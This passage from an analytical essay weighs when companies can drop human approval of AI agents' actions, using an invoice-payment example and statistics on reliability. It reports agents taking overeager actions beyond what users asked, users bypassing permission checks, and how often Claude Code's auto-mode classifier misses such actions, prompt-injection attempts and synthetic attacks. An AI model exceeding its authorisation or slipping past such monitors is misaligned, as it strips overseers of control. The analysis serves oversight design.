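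Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims like this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, in which people change their work to use it. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors reported using AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

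Much of the gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from how the surveys worded their questions. Neither figure measures the use of unsupervised agents, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. The AI Futures Project's evidence better supports the claim that staff adopt AI without their institution's approval than the claim that they let it act alone.

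The pace of diffusion may also be a poor guide to how long approval gates will last. A company needs time to connect an agent to its systems, train staff and change procedures. After that, removing an approval gate may take one click. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists obstacles such as building products, reorganising work and complying with regulation. These mostly slow the arrival of agents, though regulation is the most likely of them to keep a gate in place afterwards.

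In a May 2026 post with three co-authors, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help on certain kinds of tasks. This doesn't contradict their thesis, which is about the pace of adoption, not the limits of the technology. But they say in their newsletter that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

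The competitive argument assumes that technology will keep progressing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that those scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress. If agents stopped getting faster, the amount of work delayed by waiting for a reviewer would stop growing, although companies might still drop gates that already delay too much of the work today's agents can do.

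### How users remove gates themselves

An approval gate can also disappear without anyone in management deciding to remove it. Anthropic published figures for Claude Code, mostly from June 2026, that suggest this is common:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Users who had ever bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
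| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. It can be as harmless as listing files or as serious as deleting a database. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of those rules are much broader than they look. Five percent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. Anthropic does not say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Depending on which it is, between a quarter and a half of active command-line users had given the agent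 practically free use of the shell.

The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The 25% better describes ordinary use, but some of those sessions may have run in isolated test environments, where a mistake would do little damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these users were breaking an employer's rule. Some presumably work for themselves or for companies that allow the practice.

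Habit favors dropping approvals because each request interrupts the user, and one click can stop similar requests for good. The user gets no later prompt to restore the gate. Suppose the invoice clerk clicked "don't ask again for this supplier" for ten suppliers a month. After two years, 240 of the company's 300 suppliers would bypass the gate. The written policy would still require approval for every payment, and a manager answering a survey might honestly report that it does.

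Companies sometimes respond by changing the official rule to one users will accept. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing the checks entirely, and Gusto adopted auto mode, which checks actions automatically, to prevent this. The change removed a gate for an engineer who had approved each command by hand, but added a control for one who had bypassed every check, because auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The automated check has refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

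A supplier can also remove the gate for its customers. When Anthropic changed the default in August, new sessions started in auto mode for users on the affected plans who had never chosen a setting. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off, but someone has to notice the change and act to keep the gate, whereas the finance manager in the earlier example needed four departments' agreement to remove one.

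### What technology executives prefer

Managers may not object to dropping approval gates. In EY's February 2026 poll of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, 85% said their organisation prioritises speed to market and manages risks as the technology develops, while 15% said it prioritises exhaustive vetting before launch. The leaders also reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives lacked formal approval or oversight, and 78% of the leaders said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.

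The 85% partly reflects the options EY offered. The cautious one combined "exhaustive" vetting with "total" alignment with regulation, so even a company that tests an agent for three months, launches it with a spending limit and then watches it closely would probably choose speed. The question was also about AI strategy in general, so the result is weak evidence about approval gates for agents.

In the same poll, half the leaders said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-earning project that failed the company's safety or ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to step in. In those companies, a gate that slows an important product may last only as long as senior management supports it.

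The poll also gives some support for the view that losses lead companies to invest in control. In the previous 12 months, 45% of the leaders' organisations had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data because employees used unauthorised AI tools. 79% of the leaders planned to increase AI investment in cybersecurity, but 95% expected their company's total AI spending to rise, so the extra security spending may just be part of that overall increase.

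### Observations that would favour each side

Evidence that companies are dropping approvals in software development can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect this in a field where rivals move fast and developers can reverse many errors. The two sides' predictions differ more clearly in other cases.

| Observation | Would favour competitive erosion | Would favour normal technology |
|---|---|---|
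| Where gates go first | Wherever rivals are fastest, even if errors are serious | Where errors are cheap and reversible |
| After a serious failure | The company soon drops its new controls to keep up | The company loses customers or a licence, and rivals tighten their controls |
| What replaces a gate | Nothing, or controls that nobody tests | Controls that measurably limit harm |
| After a new liability rule | Companies find ways around it | Companies restore gates or replace them |

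The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns the second and third rows. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all tightened controls after incidents despite strong competition, which fits the normal-technology view. Most of the complete stops were short, however. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced many human reviews with AI reviews, and slightly fewer changes were reversed. But it was pursuing a productivity target set by its own management, so the case is weak evidence about pressure from rivals.

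Decisions such as loan refusals would be a better test, since the errors are serious, hard to trace and fall on people outside the company. If lenders in a competitive market reduced human review of refusals without evidence that their agents made fewer mistakes, that would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues. If they kept reviewing refusals while letting agents handle routine correspondence, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, at least where the law didn't require that review.

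Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which any company with an invoice agent could measure as the share of money paid without prior approval. But both sides could explain a rise in that share. If it went from 10% to 60% while misdirected payments fell, the company would have removed gates it no longer needed. If suppliers were meanwhile waiting longer to recover missing payments, part of the company's saving would have come at their expense.

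## Controls that can take the place of step-by-step approval

A company that removes an approval gate can still restrict the agent's access, cap its spending, delay its payments or have software check them. Some of these controls make a harmful action less likely, which lowers *p* in the cost condition, and others reduce *L*, the loss from each harmful action. If they work, a clerk's approval would prevent less additional loss.

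### What each control does to the expected loss

Narrow permissions can rule out a whole kind of harm. If the agent's login cannot edit supplier records, the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details by mistake, however unreliable it is. But permissions express only simple limits, and no login setting can express "don't pay for work we never received". *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. An automated estimate was that those controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. Many rules depend on what a file contains ("never commit secrets"), which permission settings don't inspect.

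A spending limit caps the cost of errors, though it doesn't make them rarer. A $500 limit on each payment caps the loss from a single mistake, and a daily limit of $10,000 caps the loss from a run of them. The company then knows the most it can lose in a day through these payments, even if the agent fails in a way nobody foresaw.

A company can estimate *p* before any money is at stake by running the agent in an isolated test environment, such as a copy of the accounts with no connection to the bank. Isolation is harder to keep up in daily work, since an invoice agent eventually has to reach a real bank. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and network access breaks the isolation.

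Making actions reversible lowers *L*. If the agent schedules each payment for the next working day, a clerk or supplier who notices a mistake by the evening can have the payment cancelled. If they catch half the harmful payments in time, the average loss halves. The delay matters little for a bill due in 30 days, but it could ruin a stock trade.

Automated checks can stop some harmful actions before they take effect, as a reviewer does, without making agents wait in a queue. Checks based on fixed rules are predictable but use very little information. In simulated tasks reported in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), such a check flagged an agent that was sending money to a placeholder instead of a real account number. It also raised false alarms in 22 runs. In 15 of those, the user had named the recipient only in ordinary prose, and the list of approved recipients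 did not include names given that way.

An AI model can read a policy written in prose, but it has to work out what the company has authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this with 50 scenarios, each in four versions with different authorisation. Eleven of the scenarios concern payments and procurement, where the right answer may depend on a delegated limit, a running total or a second signature. One of the checks tested, PolicyGuard, gave no valid answer on 67 of 160 test inputs, probably because its answers hit a length limit. A company therefore has to decide in advance whether an action goes ahead when the check gives no valid answer.

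Exception review uses the same checks to choose which actions a person sees. The clerk can spend ten minutes on a doubtful payment instead of three minutes on every payment. Singapore's runtime framework also proposes exception review for financial agents.

Sampling audits come too late to stop the payments they examine, but they can reveal a fault before it affects many more. They find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If 50 of the month's 1,000 payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance is about 10%.

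Stopping an agent quickly limits how often it can repeat an error. Suppose a fault misdirects all 200 payments in an overnight batch, averaging $2,000 each. If staff discover the fault in the morning, $400,000 has gone to the wrong accounts, compared with $20,000 if software halts the agent after ten payments that don't match their orders. Rollback, which restores the earlier state, can undo errors in code and accounting records but cannot recover money that the recipient has already spent.

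These controls can make an approval gate redundant even if the agent itself doesn't improve. Let *a* be the share of harmful payments that automated checks stop, and *L′* the average loss after limits and cancellations have reduced it. If the clerk never stops a good payment, approval is worth its cost only when:

*p·(1 − a)·c·L′ > r*

Here *c* is the clerk's catch rate on the payments that the checks let through. In the base example, the expected loss is $10 a payment. If the checks stop 70% of harmful payments and next-day release halves the remaining loss, the expected loss falls to $1.50 a payment. A $2 approval then costs more than it saves, even if the clerk catches every remaining harmful payment.

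### The invoice agent's new controls

The company can now sort the agent's work into action classes and choose controls for each. The monthly counts are illustrative.

| Action class | Number | Main controls | Waits for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match orders, receipts and invoices | 1,000 | Read-only access to supplier records | No |
| Pay up to $500 to a known supplier, documents agree | 700 | $10,000 daily limit, monthly audit of a sample | No |
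| Pay $500 to $10,000 to a known supplier, documents agree | 200 | $50,000 daily limit, automated check, next-day release | No |
| Pay more than $10,000 | 20 | Automated check, then a clerk | Yes |
| Pay a new supplier or a changed account | 20 | Clerk calls the supplier on a number already on file | Yes |
| Pay a bill that a check has flagged | 60 | Clerk sees the documents and the reason for the flag | Yes |
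| Change a supplier's bank details | 0 | No access | The agent cannot do it |

The agent now makes 900 of the 1,000 payments alone. If the small bills average $200, the very large ones $50,000 and the rest $3,000, those 900 payments account for about 37% of the money. The clerk can spend ten minutes on each of the other 100 payments in about 17 hours a month, compared with 50 hours to spend three minutes on each of the 1,000.

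The remaining approvals have to catch a larger share of bad payments than before to justify their cost. A very large bill had an expected loss of $100, so a $2 check needed a catch rate of only 2%. If the automated check and the chance to cancel a payment work as well here as in the base example, they reduce the expected loss to $15, and the required catch rate rises to about 13%. The expected loss is the same for a changed account, but a ten-minute call to the supplier costs about $7, so it has to catch about 44% of the bad payments. That seems achievable, since the supplier knows whether it changed banks.

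Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code describes a similar pattern. A company can write rules that always block an action, rules that block it unless the user specifically asks for it, exceptions that allow it, and rules that always require a person's approval. A general request is not specific enough. Similarly, "pay this month's bills" would not authorise the invoice agent to pay a new supplier, but an instruction naming the supplier and the amount could.

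### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these controls. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it checks each tool call in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user or company has written, then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder. The remaining actions could do more harm, and nearly all of them go to a second AI model, the classifier, which allows or blocks each one before it runs.

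By default, auto mode's classifier blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and merges of code that no person has approved. The last rule means that a person still reviews the output, even though nobody approves the steps before it. The user can lift many of these blocks with a specific instruction, but not the "hard denies", such as the block on sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination.

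When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. This is a form of rapid stopping, since repeated blocks suggest that either the agent or the check has misunderstood the task. In Anthropic's original design, the run ended at this point if no user was present to take over. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the work.

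The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first has blocked. In the engineering post, Anthropic reports a test on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

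### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. The default on the Pro, Max and Team plans changed on 14 August, as Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026).

Enterprise customers no longer have to opt in to auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's release notes show that on 19 September the company moved Enterprise users by default to a version of the check with no extra charge. On 25 September auto mode became the default for interactive sessions through other cloud providers, and the next release extended this to every plan. An Enterprise developer who opens an up-to-date copy of Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code therefore starts in auto mode, unless the developer or the company has chosen otherwise. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*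 (2026), an outside guide whose compilers checked it against the software on 12 November, confirms this. Manual approval remains the default for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for runs with no user present.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the new default would apply in most Claude apps from the following week, except for Enterprise customers. It promised to email their administrators before making the same change for them, and it doesn't appear to have announced a date. Extending the check to other apps brings it into general office work, but the test results Anthropic published in August are all from Claude Code.

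### Field and test results

Anthropic's main field evidence comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

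These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the rates of harm in ordinary use. They depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags as well as on how many harmful ones occur. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which caused serious harm. If the system flagged all 20 in each mode, plus 297 harmless sessions under manual approval and 813 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The published gap would appear even though the two modes were equally safe.

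Users also chose their own mode. Those working on live systems, where serious harm is easiest to cause, may have kept manual approval because they knew the work was risky. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so it may leave out companies with confidential code. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every severity level it tested, but that doesn't remove the selection problem. A better study would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

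Adversarial tests give cleaner but more artificial evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. When Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, it caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it includes the attacks that Anthropic used to improve it. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. The synthetic attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and an overeager action that looks like ordinary problem-solving may be harder to recognise.

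Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in material the agent reads could make it harm the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks switched off, when the average success rate was 0.09%, so the test could hardly measure how much protection auto mode adds.

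Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of these results, noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which lowers *p* and *L* in the cost condition instead of relying on a high catch rate. The company in the invoice example uses both approaches. Limits on access are more dependable because they still hold when the AI model misjudges a case.

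Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a complete replacement for human review either. It still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. In its engineering post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Few people seem to be that careful for a whole session, but someone who reviews only a handful of risky changes may be.

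*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes some customers who already divide the work this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands in their settings. These accounts show how companies can combine the controls, but they don't show how well the combination works, because Anthropic presumably chose customers who were happy with the product.

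### Why an agent and its check can fail together

It is tempting to multiply error rates. If 1 in 500 of the agent's payments is harmful and the check misses 11% of harmful actions, only about 1 payment in 4,500 should be harmful and get through. That calculation is valid only if the check is no more likely to miss this agent's errors than the errors in the test that produced the 11%. The correct formula is:

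*P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss | error)*

The last term is the chance that the check misses an error, given that this agent has made it. If the check misses half of the errors this agent actually makes, 1 payment in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. On 12,000 payments a year, that is 12 harmful payments instead of two or three. The same applies to a second automated check. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 5% if the second missed half of what the first missed.

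An AI check can make the same mistake as the agent it reviews, for several reasons. The two may come from the same company and have been trained on similar data. They may even be the same model. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 but can run on the agent's model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The check and the agent may also rely on the same misleading document. If a Canadian supplier bills C$4,000 on an invoice that shows only "$4,000", an agent that reads the amount as US dollars will overpay by more than $1,000, and a second model reading the same invoice may well make the same error.

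In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. An overeager agent makes much the same error when it takes a vague request as permission. Both models read the same ambiguous words from the user. Anthropic says it has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

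Anthropic tries to keep the classifier independent of the agent by limiting what the classifier sees. In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. Without it, however, the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made the name up.

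There seem to be no public measurements of how much the errors of an agent and its check overlap. Anthropic's test with 1,053 reviewers gives some evidence on a similar question, whether people catch what the check misses. The reviewers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that the check allowed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both people and software.

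This affects whether the approvals the company has kept are worth their cost. The checks and the chance to cancel left an expected loss of $15 on each very large bill. A clerk who catches 13.6% of the remaining bad payments saves $2.04 per bill, just enough to cover the $2 cost of the review, while one who catches 5.2% saves only 78 cents. To do better, the clerk needs evidence that the agent and the check did not have, such as the supplier's answer on the phone. Controls that don't involve judging the payment avoid this problem. For example, a $10,000 daily limit works even when the agent, the check and the clerk have all misread the same invoice.

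## How much evidence would justify removing an approval

Limits and automated checks reduce the loss from bad payments, but a company that wants to drop an approval gate still needs to know how often its agent makes them. Suppose a company larger than the one in the earlier examples has an agent that makes 500 payments a day, and two months of thorough checks have found no failures, meaning no payments for the wrong amount, to the wrong account or for goods that never arrived. Even an agent that occasionally fails could produce this record by chance.

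### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that a payment fails. If it is the same for every payment, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of *n* clean payments in a row is *(1 − p)^n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

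Taking natural logarithms gives *n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

If a company sees no failures in n payments, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 payments without a failure, or 60 days at 500 a day, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 fails. Showing that fewer than 1 in a million fails would take 3 million payments, or more than 16 years. If one payment fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the company would need about 47,000 payments instead of 30,000 to support the 1-in-10,000 claim.

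Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is and sees it run for a time *t₀* without failing. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then *t₀/(t₀ + t)*. By this formula, after 30,000 payments without a failure, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be free of failures is only 50%, and the chance of a year without a failure is about 14%.

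Their main concern was software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft systems with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By their formula, a system would have to run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds of running another billion without one. Prior evidence can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

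### How much proof each kind of payment needs

Most payments don't need anything like aircraft reliability. By the earlier cost condition, a check that costs *r* and stops no good payments is worthwhile only while *p* is above *r/(c·L)*, where *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *L* is the loss from a bad payment. To show that *p* is below that level, the company needs this many clean payments:

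*n = 3·c·L/r*

The evidence needed therefore rises in proportion to the loss. The table uses the smaller company's monthly volumes and assumes that checking a payment costs $2 and that checks catch half of all bad payments.

| Type of payment | Loss if bad | Gate stops paying below | Clean payments needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bill, 700 a month | $200 | 1 failure in 50 | 150 | About a week |
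| Medium bill, 200 a month | $3,000 | 1 in 750 | 2,250 | About 11 months |
| Very large bill, 20 a month | $50,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 37,500 | About 156 years |

The company can settle the question for small bills in a week, but its own record can't provide enough evidence for very large bills, because the most damaging payments are also the rarest. This would be true even if the agent never made a mistake. Some of the lag between what agents can do and what they are allowed to do may therefore last because nobody can demonstrate the ability, rather than because of regulators or nervous managers.

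Anything that lowers *L* shortens the wait. If releasing payments the next day lets staff recover half the losses, the company needs half as many clean payments. Companies using the same agent could also pool their records, although their suppliers and settings would differ.

The 95% standard is a choice. Littlewood and Strigini cite a formula that gives someone with no prior knowledge, who has seen *n* successes in *n* trials, an expected chance of success on the next trial of *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*. The expected failure rate is then about 1/*n*, a third of the bound from the rule of three. A company that cared only about average costs could therefore drop the gate after a third as many clean payments. Waiting for 95% confidence reduces the risk that the clean record was luck, but in the meantime the company pays for checks that probably cost more than they save.

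### When reviewers miss the failures

These calculations assume that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the company knows only that its clerks approved 30,000 payments and caught no bad ones, the clerks may have missed them. Clerks who catch a fraction *c* of failures see them at a rate of *p·c*, so the rule of three gives *p* < 3/(*c·n*). If they catch 13.6%, like the reviewers in Anthropic's test, the company can conclude from 30,000 approvals only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,360. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 220,000 payments without catching a failure, which would take 441 days instead of 60.

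The approval record can still show whether the gate is worth its cost. If clerks catch nothing in *n* payments, the gate probably saves less than 3*L/n* per payment, where *L* is the loss from a bad payment. This holds whatever share of bad payments the clerks catch. If a bad payment loses $5,000 and a check costs $2, then after 7,500 approvals without a catch, the gate probably costs more than it saves. The payments may still be unsafe, because clerks could be missing failures. If they are missing failures often, the company needs a better check, and removing the old one would save only the cost of the clerks' time.

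Complaints reveal some of the failures that reviewers miss. A supplier who hasn't been paid will usually get in touch, but one who has been paid twice may not. The company therefore needs to look for failures itself.

One method is to plant test errors. Suppose the company adds 100 fake bad requests to the 30,000 real ones, and the clerks catch 50. Their true catch rate on such requests is then probably between 40% and 60%. With the cautious figure of 40%, the bound improves from 1 in 1,360 to about 1 in 4,000. The payment software must block the fakes even if a clerk approves them. The fakes must also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a clerk who spots an absurd amount may still miss a plausible invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. If the fakes are too frequent, the clerks will be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high.

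Another way to gather evidence is to run the agent alongside staff without letting it make payments. Staff process each invoice as before, the agent records what it would have paid, and software compares the two. Staff don't see the agent's answer, so they can't defer to it. The comparison also exposes staff mistakes. If staff misdirect 3 payments in 1,000, they will cause about 90 disagreements over 30,000 payments. It misses any error that staff and the agent both make, such as reading Canadian dollars as US dollars. Continuing the comparison is also expensive. At 15 minutes an invoice, 500 invoices a day require about 16 full-time staff, although a company that hasn't yet handed over the work is already paying them.

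Thoroughly auditing a random sample of payments often takes less time than gathering the same evidence from routine approvals. An auditor who compares a payment with the bank record, the delivery and the supplier's own account should find nearly every failure. If the audits find no failures, about 4,080 of them support the same bound on the failure rate as 30,000 approvals by clerks who catch 13.6% of failures. At ten minutes each, the audits take 680 hours, while the approvals take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. The company can audit payments before releasing them, so it can collect this evidence without removing the gate.

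### Changes, attacks and clustered errors

Even a perfect audit covers only one version of the agent, doing one mix of work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of unlimited severity, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can restore confidence. If the agent's supplier updates the model every month, each version makes about 15,000 payments before the next replaces it, so the live record for the current version cannot support a bound better than 1 in 5,000.

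How earlier versions turned out is some evidence about later ones. If 12 updates in a row have turned out well and the company knows nothing else about them, the formula for repeated successes gives a 93% chance that the next one will too, but only about a 50% chance that all of the next 12 will.

One advantage of software is that a company can test it on old work. It can run a new version on 30,000 archived invoices overnight and compare the results with the correct payments, instead of waiting 60 days. But the archive won't contain next month's frauds or a new supplier's invoice format. A company that keeps adjusting the agent until it passes also learns less from each successful test, because the agent may become good at those invoices in particular.

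New kinds of work cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that a test predicts future reliability only if its cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 clean payments went to foreign suppliers. The company can claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 for its current mix of payments, but only 1 in 100 for foreign ones. If it then expands abroad, the 1 in 100 bound becomes the relevant one.

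Fraudsters break the assumption of a constant failure rate because they choose which invoices the agent sees. An agent may pay correctly for a year because nobody has tried to deceive it, then fail repeatedly once someone finds a trick that works. A longer record of ordinary payments wouldn't reveal this weakness. The company would have to hire people to attack the agent, and it would still need a limit on how much a successful attacker could steal.

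Errors also come in clusters. A changed file format might cause the agent to misread every invoice for a day. For such faults, 60 days of clean payments are closer to 60 observations than to 30,000, and they rule out only a fault rate above about 1 day in 20. Processing more invoices a day would add little evidence, so the company has to watch for longer or test under more varied conditions.

The rule of three limits how often failures happen but not how much they cost. After 30,000 clean payments, 1 payment in 10,000 could still trigger a $2 million loss, an average of $200 a payment. Bringing that average down to $2, the price of a check, would require evidence of fewer than 1 such loss in a million payments. A $10,000 daily limit would solve the problem without waiting for that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in British nuclear power, where guidelines barred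 assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### What reliability research has found

Public tests of AI agents mostly measure average success. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks nearly five hours long with a 50% success rate, but the length fell to 27 minutes at 80%. An agent handling 500 payments a day would get 100 wrong each day at 80% success and one wrong every two days at 99.9%. Extrapolating from METR's two figures to 99.9% would be unsafe, because agents don't seem equally likely to fail in every minute of work. If they were, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length, but it was less than a tenth.

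*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure the aspects of reliability that average success rates leave out. The researchers gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones in general work.

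An agent's average success rate isn't enough to justify removing an approval, because it doesn't show how consistent the agent is on each task. Their consistency score for a task is *(2s − 1)²*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Suppose two invoice agents are each right 60% of the time. The first always handles the same 60% of invoices correctly, so the company can let it pay those and keep a gate on the rest. The second succeeds on three attempts in five at every invoice, so no approval rule can separate its good work from its bad work. Consistency was low across the models tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

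Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents were more confident about the tasks they got right. Exception review depends on this if the agent decides which cases to send to a person. Newer models were generally better in this respect in customer service but not in general work, where some of the most recent were worse. In customer service, the newest models broke the rules much less often overall, but the most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

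The tests are too small to establish when a company should remove a gate. The customer-service set had 26 usable tasks, and by the rule of three, even an agent that succeeded on all of them could fail on up to about 1 in 9 similar tasks. Running the same tasks five times measures consistency but adds little evidence about new ones. The general set had 165 tasks, which would lower that limit to 1 in 55 for an agent that succeeded on all of them. The study also left out deliberate attacks and used an AI model to judge violations, which may have introduced errors.

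Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live work. They think these minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful if a person checks its work but is unacceptable if nobody does. They also argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only near perfect accuracy, and current models are a long way from that.

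### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Aviation regulators have a long record of relaxing a rule as evidence accumulated. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In March 2000 it issued criteria for flying up to 207 minutes from an airport, according to the list of earlier guidance in an FAA advisory circular. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned this guidance into a formal rule and expanded it.

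Each extension depended on how often engines shut down in flight. For a 120-minute approval, the FAA requires the worldwide fleet with a given aircraft and engine combination to have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours, with no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. After approval, the rate has to stay at or below 0.02 for approvals of up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for most longer ones (FAA, 2007). An airline normally needed a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes before it could move to 180 (Federal Register, 2003).

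The regulators wanted to prevent both engines failing on one flight, but this was far too rare to measure directly. They instead measured engine shutdowns, which were more common and had to happen before a double failure could. At the 120-minute limit, 250,000 engine-hours would include about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate, so the regulators did not have to rely on a clean record.

On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 hours. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one engine stops on about 1 flight in 3,100. If the other then has to run alone for three hours, it fails in about 1 case in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on about 1 flight in 52 million. Defense Daily reported that the fleet was by then achieving 0.01, half the limit for 180-minute approval. But the failures may not be independent, because contaminated fuel or the same maintenance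 mistake can stop both engines, just as one misleading invoice can fool both an agent and its automated check.

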